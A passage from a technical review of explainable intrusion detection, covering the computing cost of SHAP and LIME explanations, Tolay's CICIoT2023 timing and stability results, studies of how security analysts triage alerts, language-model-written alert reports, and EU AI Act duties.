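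On the present evidence, readability alone does not make a model transfer better. The likely advantage of a readable model is that a person can inspect and repair it. An engineer who saw "no destination port" at the top of a short tree could delete that branch before installing the tree, whereas with a neural network she would need SHAP to find the problem and retraining to fix it. None of these studies measured whether such edits help, except that Kılıç and Şengül's random forest gained about 0.04 when the port was removed.

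A test could settle this if it let engineers edit the models. Researchers would take packet recordings made by different teams on at least four networks, such as those of an office, a home, a factory and a hospital, and run them all through the same flow meter. They would train a small decision tree, a rule list, an additive model, boosted trees and a deep neural network separately on each network's data. Engineers would then have a fixed number of hours to improve each model without seeing the network it would be tested on. They would read the small models directly and use SHAP for the others. The controls would be unedited copies and copies with as many features removed at random as the engineers had removed.

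The researchers would report how many attacks each model catches at a fixed false-positive rate and with the natural mix of traffic, alongside the score of a detector that always raises an alarm. They could then retrain every model in the same way on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labelled local records and repeat the test. If the edited readable models caught more attacks than the edited deep network on the unseen networks, transparency would improve detection there. If only the unedited models differed, the cause would be model size rather than readability.

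## What explanations cost in time and computing power

A detector that explains its alerts still has to keep up with the traffic. Many detectors run at a gateway, the device through which a network's traffic enters and leaves, and a busy gateway may handle thousands of flows per second. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* sets a limit of 100 microseconds per flow, which lets one processor core handle 10,000 flows per second. Its tree ensembles needed 8.6 to 37.3 microseconds per flow, including feature preparation. That leaves at most about 90 microseconds for an explanation, and nearly every explanation method takes longer. If the gateway blocks traffic automatically, computing an explanation first can also delay the response, according to *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation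 at the IoT Edge* (2026).

### Why some methods need many runs of the detector

LIME and SHAP explain a detector's output by running it on altered copies of a flow, so the time for one explanation is roughly the number of copies times the duration of one run. *Intelligent defense at the edge*, a survey of detectors for small devices, reports that an explanation usually takes 10 to 100 runs. But *An Explainable Attention-Enhanced Deep Learning Model for Memory-Forensic Malware Detection* used 1,000 altered copies for each LIME explanation, and a single SHAP explanation with 1,000 sets of known features and 100 comparison flows takes 100,000 runs.

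The LSTM in *An Explainable LSTM-Based Intrusion Detection System Optimized by Firefly Algorithm* takes about 8.5 milliseconds per flow, so 1,000 runs one after another would take 8.5 seconds and 100,000 would take about 14 minutes. Graphics cards shorten this by doing many runs at once, but those runs must fit in memory together. *ShaTS* (2025), which tested explanations for anomaly detectors in industrial networks, found that SHAP often needed more than the 16 GB available on the card. Researchers therefore tend to explain only a few flows. To keep the computation manageable, Ayan and colleagues explained 100 flows, about 0.4% of their test set, using 100 comparison flows.

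Gradient methods need far fewer runs, because one backward pass gives the gradient for every feature, however many there are. DeepLIFT also needs only one pass, and Integrated Gradients needs one for each point on its path. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019) measured the difference on four deep networks that detect malware or vulnerable code. Plain gradients took between 8 microseconds and 11 milliseconds per sample. LEMNA, which fits a surrogate to altered copies much as LIME does, took between 2.6 and 690 seconds, not counting the time to create the copies and run the network on them.

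### Measured times for deep detectors

Few researchers measure how long it takes to generate explanations for deep-learning intrusion detectors. *Performance Analysis of Explainable Deep Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for IoT Networks*, a systematic review, calls the lack of reported computing requirements a major barrier to practical use.

The available measurements for deep detectors fit the pattern above. In the audit by El-Mahmoud and colleagues, protocol-aware DeepLIFT took 6.7 milliseconds per explanation, Integrated Gradients 54.6 milliseconds and LIME about 1.7 seconds. *HED-ID* reports that SHAP added only about 3 to 4 milliseconds per flow for a recurrent network, and describes this as acceptable for critical alerts but less so for continuous monitoring. SHAP's time depends heavily on the number of copies and the hardware, so a SHAP timing means little without both.

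Faster versions of SHAP shorten explanation time somewhat. *XAInomaly* (2025) tested one on an autoencoder for radio-network traffic, and the time to explain a six-hour profile fell from 15.87 to 11.21 seconds. This 29% reduction is small next to the gap between LIME and DeepLIFT.

### Detection and explanation times for tree models

The most detailed measurements concern trees, not deep networks. Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, compared four models on CICIoT2023 and timed their explanations.

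Tolay first cleaned the data. Of 46,775,660 valid rows, 25,641,309 (54.8%) were copies of another row in all 39 features. Tolay kept one row from each group of copies and deleted any combination of feature values that appeared under more than one label, including 905 labeled as both harmless and attack traffic. The cleaning removed 57% of the attack rows but only 0.5% of the harmless ones, probably because floods send nearly the same traffic over and over. Tolay split the remaining 20.6 million rows into training, validation and test sets with no row in common.

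About 95% of the test rows are attacks, so Tolay also tested on a balanced sample with 163,513 rows of each kind. The first three columns of figures come from that sample. The times are for 5,000 flows on a computer with a 10-core processor. Tolay did not time explanations for logistic regression.

| Model | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 | Detection time | Explanation time | Explanations per second |
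|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 83.0% | 30.8% | 0.776 | – | – | – |
| Decision tree | 97.2% | 0.97% | 0.981 | 0.0004 s | 5.64 s | 886 |
| Random forest | 96.9% | 0.23% | 0.983 | 0.025 s | 700.8 s | 7.1 |
| XGBoost | 97.2% | 0.46% | 0.984 | 0.004 s | 1.47 s | 3,399 |

The three tree models are almost equal in F1, but on a million harmless flows the decision tree would raise about 9,700 false alarms, XGBoost 4,600 and the forest 2,300. Logistic regression is much worse. Its F1 rises to 0.898 on the attack-heavy test, but it still flags 31% of harmless traffic.

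Some of these scores may depend on how the dataset was made. The packet-count column separates the two classes best, with a median of 10 for harmless rows and 100 for attacks. Such round numbers look more like a recording setting than a property of attacks. When Tolay removed the column and retrained XGBoost, F1 changed by 0.00002, so other columns contain much the same information.

Tolay computed the explanations with TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree models. It follows the branches of each tree instead of running the model on altered copies of the input, and its computation grows with the number of leaves and the square of the depth. The forest had 150 trees of up to 20 levels, while XGBoost had 300 trees of up to eight. This difference in depth probably explains much of why the forest's explanations took 476 times as long as XGBoost's. Tolay did not fix the number of processor threads,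 so differences in processor use may also have contributed. Tolay timed each model's explanations only once, on 5,000 flows.

Explaining the forest took about 28,000 times as long as running it, compared with 13,000 times for the decision tree and 358 times for XGBoost. The decision tree's ratio is high only because the tree runs so fast. A tree small enough to read would not need TreeSHAP, but Tolay's could have 20 levels, so it may well be too large to read.

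### How many processors a stream of alerts needs

The number of processors needed is

processors = alerts per second × seconds per explanation.

If a gateway sees 10,000 flows per second and flags 1% of them, it produces 100 alerts per second. The forest takes 700.8 / 5,000 = 0.14016 seconds per explanation, so explaining every alert needs 100 × 0.14016 = 14.016 processors, and the team would have to buy 15. During a flood attack, nearly every flow may trigger an alert.

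| Model | Time per explanation | Processors for 100 alerts per second | Processors for 10,000 alerts per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.29 ms | 1 (3% busy) | 3 |
| Decision tree | 1.13 ms | 1 (11% busy) | 12 |
| Random forest | 140 ms | 15 | 1,402 |

Each processor here is a 10-core chip like the one in Tolay's computer. A gateway's chip is usually much slower, so a gateway would need more of them. XGBoost's time also assumes that alerts arrive in large batches. Explaining a single flow on its own took 3.3 milliseconds, so one such processor could explain about 300 alerts per second if it handled each as it came in.

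These figures don't apply to a deep detector, because TreeSHAP works only on tree-based models. LIME takes 1.7 seconds per explanation on a deep network, so it would need about 170 machines to explain 100 alerts per second, while DeepLIFT would need one machine because it takes 6.7 milliseconds.

### Stability under small changes

Explaining the forest takes more computation than explaining either of the other two models, but its explanations were the most stable. To test stability, Tolay changed nine traffic measurements, such as packet rate and average packet size, in 50 harmless and 50 attack flows. The changes were scaled to 1% of each measurement's interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of its values. Tolay kept a changed flow only if the model gave it the same class and its attack probability moved by no more than 0.05.

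| Model | Overlap of the top five features (Jaccard) | Average change in the attributions | For harmless flows | For attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Random forest | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| XGBoost | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

The last three columns are relative to the size of the attributions, so lower is better. A typical small change replaced one of XGBoost's top five features. All three models had less stable attributions for attacks, which analysts most need explained, than for harmless flows. Doubling the size of the changes lowered XGBoost's overlap to 0.75 and the forest's to 0.86.

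The forest's explanations require 476 times as much computing and increase overlap by only about 0.10.

### Explaining only some flows

Explaining only the alerts cut computation by about 51% on the balanced test, but it explained none of the missed attacks, because the detector had labelled them harmless. Explaining only uncertain flows, those with an attack probability between 0.40 and 0.60, cut computation by more than 99.5% but left out almost every attack, including most of the ones the models missed.

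Tolay therefore tried a third policy, which explains every alert plus any flow whose attack probability exceeds a very low threshold. Tolay set the threshold so that 90% or 95% of the attacks the model had missed in the validation data were above it. For XGBoost, the 95% threshold was 0.0065.

| Model | Saved at 90% of missed attacks, balanced test | Saved at 95%, balanced test | Saved at 90%, attack-heavy test | Saved at 95%, attack-heavy test |
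|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 28.4% | 15.2% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| Random forest | 31.2% | 22.6% | 3.6% | 2.5% |
| XGBoost | 32.2% | 23.5% | 3.7% | 2.6% |

The savings nearly disappear on the attack-heavy test because 95% of its flows are attacks and the policy explains almost every attack. The savings are estimated from the number of explanations, not from measured times.

Real networks differ from both tests because nearly all their traffic is harmless. Tolay's figures imply that XGBoost's policy explains about 36% of harmless flows at the 90% setting and 53% at the 95% setting. At a gateway with 10,000 mostly harmless flows per second, that is 3,600 to 5,300 explanations per second. Explaining only the alerts would require about 46 per second, given XGBoost's false-positive rate. The extra explanations would be useful only if somebody looked at flows that raised no alert. Detailed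 explanations may also inform attackers, which is another reason not to produce and store them for every flow.

Reusing explanations may save more. TreeSHAP gives identical rows identical explanations, so a program that stored each result could have skipped 54.8% of the work on the original CICIoT2023 without changing any explanation. Tolay's timings don't include this saving because the duplicate rows had already been removed.

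*AdaptiveDeltaXAI* (Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues, 2026) reuses explanations for recurrent and transformer networks that monitor temperature and power in data centres. Each new explanation shows why the anomaly score has changed since the last reading and takes 260 gradient calculations. A controller requests a new explanation when the latest score is unusually far from the running average, the inputs have drifted, or the last explanation is too old. Otherwise it shows the previous explanation, labelled as such.

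On 48 hours of artificial data, the controller triggered a new explanation at 8.1% of the temperature readings and 4.6% of the power readings. The average time per reading fell from 62.6 to 9.75 milliseconds on a graphics card. On recordings from three real servers, every anomaly received at least one new explanation, compared with 83% when the same number of explanations were computed at regular intervals. On a fourth dataset, the figures were 75% and 53%. The approach could suit flood attacks, where thousands of similar flows arrive together, but Rajkumar and colleagues did not test it on network attacks. A reused explanation could be wrong for an unrelated flow that arrives before the next new one.

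Even a small device can run SHAP if alerts are rare. *Real-World Deployment and Performance Characterisation of Fog-Based Deep Learning* (2026) describes a Raspberry Pi 4, a single-board computer, that predicts temperatures in refrigerated transport and runs SHAP only after predicting a problem. Average processor use was 1.89% without SHAP and 2.42% with it. A gateway under attack would have to explain far more alerts.

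## Whether explanations help security analysts

Explanations justify their computing time only if they help analysts make better or faster decisions. Researchers have tested whether they do much less than they have tested detectors. Most of the evidence comes from interviews and ratings, and the studies that observed analysts at work used alerts from rule-based tools rather than deep-learning detectors.

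### What an analyst does with an alert

Analysts usually work in a security operations centre, a team that monitors an organisation's networks, often around the clock. A first-line analyst, typically a junior, opens each alert and dismisses it or passes it to a more experienced colleague. Kersten, Darré and colleagues (2024), in *A Security Alert Investigation Tool Supporting Tier 1 Analysts*, describe these investigations as the first gateway to escalation and response. If first-line analysts wrongly dismiss an attack, the team may not notice it for a long time. This is likely to happen because there are so many alerts. Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust*, cite an average of 3,832 alerts per centre per day, 62% of which analysts ignore.

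Suppose a detector raises an alert because an internal machine contacted 900 ports on a server within a minute. The analyst needs to know what the machine is, whether it has done this before and whether any of the connections succeeded. If the company's inventory lists it as the machine that runs scheduled vulnerability scans, she can dismiss the alert. A SHAP list with "destination ports" at the top shows why the detector raised the alert but gives her none of this information. To help her, an explanation would have to add evidence she can check, a likely type of attack and a sensible next step.

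### What practitioners say they want

Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues, in *Everybody’s Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, interviewed 18 practitioners in 2021 and 2022, including first-line analysts, team leads and developers. They showed participants four kinds of explanation and asked whether each would help.

| Explanation | Expected it to help | Had already encountered it |
|---|---|---|
| Features that mattered most | 15 | 3 |
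| The model's confidence | 14 | 7 |
| Similar past examples | 16 | 3 |
| The flagged object's history | 16 | 4 |

Most of the approval therefore came from people judging explanations they had never used. Ten participants wanted explanations to check whether the model was right, and nine wanted them to understand the attack. Nobody mentioned the model's confidence as useful for understanding an attack, since a figure of 90% does not describe what happened.

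Participants asked for things that attributions do not provide. One wanted to know which addresses and ports to block, but warned that specific advice is riskier than a general explanation because a wrong action could make matters worse. Another said his team already had approved response procedures, which a tool's suggestions might contradict. Several worried that a wrong explanation would lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack.

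Most participants saw poor detection, especially false alarms, as a key obstacle to adopting learned tools, so explanations alone would not be enough to persuade them. Participants also did not always find rules easier to interpret, particularly when the rules were complex or written by someone else. A readable detector learned from data would have the same drawback, since analysts would not have written its rules.

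### Right decisions, wrong reasons

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested how well analysts understand alerts without help from explainable AI. Twelve full-time analysts at one European centre had 30 minutes to judge six sets of real alarms from their own systems. They decided whether each was a false alarm and wrote down why.

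| Alarm | Real threat | Right decisions, of 12 | Right decisions with a valid reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled vulnerability scan | No | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' ordinary traffic | No | 11 | 1 |
| Contact with an attacker's control server | Yes | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity check | No | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated packets on unstable Wi-Fi | No | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious PowerShell script | Yes | 10 | 4 |

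The analysts got 60 of 72 decisions right, or 83%, while someone who called every alarm false would have got 67%. Only 22 of those 60 came with a valid reason, according to the study's summary, though the figures in the table add up to 23. The study's case list also labels the Windows check a false alarm, but a footnote labels it a true one because that machine should never have made such a check. If the footnote is correct, nine of the decisions counted as right were wrong.

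Moosmann and colleagues conclude that the analysts relied on intuition. Time pressure may also have played a part, since the analysts had about five minutes per case. Someone can also understand an alarm without describing it well. Neither experience nor confidence predicted whether an analyst gave good reasons. The analysts who did best compared several log fields and looked up machines in the inventory.

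Many participants complained of missing information, but nearly all of it was in the logs or the inventory. This suggests that explanations would help most by showing analysts the relevant record. For the developers' traffic, a note that a firewall rule permits these connections would probably have helped more than a ranking of flow features.

### A tool that gathers the evidence

*A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert* (Kersten, Beelen and colleagues) examines what junior analysts look at before they decide on an alert. Five analysts at a commercial centre thought aloud during a total of 400 alert investigations. The alerts came from signatures and log rules. Because successful attacks are rare, the researchers replayed ten of them into the centre's sensors.

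The researchers then built a tool that shows four kinds of evidence in tabs beside the alert. It fills in some of the evidence automatically and prepares searches for the rest. A year later, four other analysts used the tool for 36 investigations of alerts from the first experiment. The table shows how often analysts consulted each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | Attacks, no tool | Attacks, with tool | Other alerts, no tool | Other alerts, with tool |
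|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule behind the alert and its relevance | 80% | 100% | 49% | 100% |
| Related or earlier alerts | 50% | 100% | 48% | 75% |
| What the internal machine was doing | 98% | 95% | 97% | 94% |
| Signs of the attack or attacker | 89% | 100% | 54% | 69% |

The first row matters for readable detectors because a signature rule already explains its alert exactly, yet analysts without the tool looked into the rule in only about half of their investigations. Some had seen the rule so often that they felt no need to. Analysts may not read an explanation that takes effort to find, even if it is accurate.

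Kersten and colleagues found that the median number of actions in an attack investigation fell from 8 to 5.5 with the tool, and they treat fewer actions as faster work. For other alerts, the tool didn't reduce the number of actions, and analysts sometimes kept looking for evidence after they had enough to dismiss the alert. The researchers compared different people a year apart, with only 20 attack investigations in the second group, and counted evidence and actions rather than correct decisions.

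They do cite an earlier experiment of their own that measured correctness. Junior analysts who followed the same four-part procedure had 167% higher odds of classifying an alert correctly. An analyst who would otherwise be right half the time would be right about 73% of the time. The result shows that structured evidence can improve decisions, although the procedure does not explain a detector. Any explanation method should be able to match that improvement.

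### Trust, satisfaction and better decisions

An analyst can trust a detector more, or like its explanations, without making better decisions. Suppose 10 of 100 alerts are real attacks. Without explanations, she escalates 8 of the attacks and 9 of the false alarms, so she is right about 89 alerts. When every alert comes with a persuasive explanation, she escalates all 10 attacks but also 45 false alarms, so she is right about only 55. She follows the detector far more often, and would probably report greater trust in it if surveyed.

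*Explainable AI for Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Durojaye and Naiseh, measures only evaluators' opinions. They trained XGBoost on features chosen by a random forest, reached 99% accuracy, and showed LIME explanations to nine evaluators: three academics, three machine-learning engineers, two contributors to a programming forum and one working cybersecurity engineer. Six trusted the model based on its explanations, and five said they might use it to make decisions.

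One questionnaire statement was that the model is reliable and can be counted on to be correct all the time. Five evaluators considered the model reliable. But no detector is always correct, so an expert with well-placed trust should disagree with the statement, and the questionnaire counts over-reliance as a success. The evaluation was also unlikely to expose gaps in the model. Obtaining an administrator's command shell is one of the most obvious signs of a user-to-root attack, and the number of failed logins is one of the most obvious signs of password guessing. The random forest gave almost no weight to either, and the final 15 features probably excluded both.

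Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 security professionals and interviewed 24 analysts. Participants were willing to accept less accurate output if its explanation seemed relevant and cited evidence, which can lead to over-reliance. Rastogi and colleagues warn that junior analysts may put blind faith in an authoritative-looking explanation they don't fully understand, while experienced threat hunters may ignore one that seems too simple. They propose adjusting the level of detail to the analyst's role and the urgency of the alert, with a short summary during first-line triage and Shapley plots only for specialists.

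Kalakoti and colleagues compared attributions with the features that analysts consider important, but did not test whether seeing the attributions changed any decisions. Moosmann and colleagues found 55 user studies in the literature, 34 of them based on interviews and only seven on field exercises. None of the studies described here randomly assigned analysts to work with or without a learned detector's explanations, so they can't show whether such explanations save time or prevent mistakes.

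### Explanations in the analysts' own terms

*Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Kumar and Thing, July 2026) presents EXP-SEC, a framework designed to close the gap between feature scores and the way analysts think. The framework works on an existing deep detector in three stages.

1. A forensic module finds the packets or flow that probably caused the alert.
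2. An explanation module scores features and groups of features. A feature can belong to several groups, and some groups can count for more than others.
3. A mapping module translates the scores, in several steps, into concepts that analysts use.

Overlapping groups suit network data. The number of SYN flags, for instance, belongs with both the other TCP fields and the features that describe how connections open. An explainer that must put it in only one group may miss a pattern that depends on the other. In the last stage, high scores for SYN flags, short flows and many destination ports might become "one machine is probing a server for open services", which an analyst can check directly.

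Kumar and Thing compared EXP-SEC with xNIDS, the explainer that also writes blocking rules. EXP-SEC did better on measures that account for groups and their overlaps, and about as well on older measures such as the deletion test, stability and the number of features an explanation needs. They also demonstrated the final format on one detector. The main results are explanation metrics, so they support the second stage much better than the third. Translation can introduce new errors, since the same feature scores could fit both an intruder's port scan and the company's own vulnerability scan.

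### Explanations written by a language model

Language models can turn a detector's output into fluent paragraphs. Ahmed (2025), in *Enhancing Explainability and Performance in Intrusion Detection Systems using Deep Learning Models*, passed predictions on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 to several open models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The detectors were about 98% accurate overall but weak on infiltration and web attacks. Ahmed's tests of the explanations include readability formulas such as the Flesch-Kincaid grade,

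grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59.

The readability formula measures the length of words and sentences, so a false explanation can score as well as a true one. Without attributions, a language model can describe why a flow might be an attack, but it has no access to the detector's reasons. Ahmed leaves combining SHAP with the language model for future work.

*From Detection to Response* (2026) also has the model recommend a response. Its detector labels each flow as harmless, a denial-of-service (DoS) attack or a distributed DoS attack, and the system then writes a report in four steps.

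1. It selects five features, using gradients and the researchers' own knowledge of which features matter for security.
2. It looks up each feature in a dictionary that gives a plain description and a possible security meaning.
3. It searches 5,234 passages from 14 security documents, such as guidelines from the US standards agency NIST and the ATT&CK catalogue. The search combines matching words with similarity of meaning, and a second model picks the best five passages.
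4. Llama 3, running locally so that network data stays private, writes a report with the evidence, the confidence, the threat and recommended actions, citing the documents.

The retrieved passages are meant to keep the model from inventing advice. To test this, the researchers generated 36 reports with and without the passages and compared them with reference texts. With retrieval, the overlap in single words rose from 0.47 to 0.63 and the overlap in word pairs from 0.14 to 0.31. But the researchers had compiled the reference texts largely from documents the system searches, so a report that copied a retrieved passage would score well. They acknowledge that the gains come from incorporating text from the reference sources, and no analyst used the reports.

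About 93% of the reports cited NIST and 87% cited ATT&CK, but these counts don't show whether the cited passages support the advice. For a stricter check, a program could confirm that the addresses, ports and feature values match the flow record and that each cited document exists, and an expert could judge whether the cited passage supports the recommendation. Researchers could also test whether a report reflects the detector by altering the feature that mattered most and seeing whether the stated reason changes.

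Some reports would be misleading even with accurate citations. The dictionary interprets a time-to-live value of 245 in UNSW-NB15 as a possible sign of forged packets, although high values in that dataset mostly reflect the layout of the test network. The language model would then write a plausible account of an attack based on this artifact. The researchers also relabelled several attack types in UNSW-NB15, including exploits and reconnaissance, as distributed denial of service. An analyst facing a break-in attempt could therefore receive well-sourced advice on handling a denial-of-service attack.

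The system also responds fully automatically to alerts with a confidence of at least 0.95. The detector's confidence was between 0.98 and 1.00 for most correct predictions on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, so most alerts would get an automated response, and an analyst might read the explanation only after the system had acted.

### What the EU AI Act asks

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, does not generally require explanations from a detector used only for cybersecurity. For high-risk systems, Article 13 requires providers to make the system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output, and Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system and remain aware of the risk of over-reliance. Annex III classes safety components of critical digital infrastructure as high-risk, but recital 55 excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity, though the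 recital guides interpretation and is not binding. A detector could still count as high-risk if an employer also used it to monitor and evaluate employees' behaviour, a separate high-risk use in Annex III. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported that month.

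### A study that would show a benefit

A convincing study would measure analysts' decisions on alerts whose true cause the researchers know. The researchers would run a deep detector on recorded traffic from a working network, add replayed attacks, and draw a set of alerts that includes many false alarms. Analysts from several security operations centres would have their usual logs and inventory for every alert. For each analyst, the researchers would randomly divide the alerts into three groups: those with no explanation, those with the detector's explanation, and those with a decoy explanation taken from a different alert of the same predicted type. If decoys helped as much as real explanations, the benefit would come from being shown an explanation rather than from its content.

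The number of decisions needed in each group, for the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct decisions in the two groups being compared. Taking Moosmann and colleagues' 83% as the starting point, detecting an improvement to 90% would need about 370 decisions per group, or 1,110 in all. That is 28 analysts judging 40 alerts each, a little over three hours' work per person at five minutes an alert. The real number would be higher, because decisions by the same analyst resemble one another.

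The researchers would separately report the share of attacks escalated, the share of false alarms dismissed and the time per alert, since an explanation could improve one and worsen another. They would also ask analysts how much they trusted each explanation. Explanations would be helpful if analysts caught more attacks or worked faster without escalating more false alarms, and also trusted the detector less when it was wrong.
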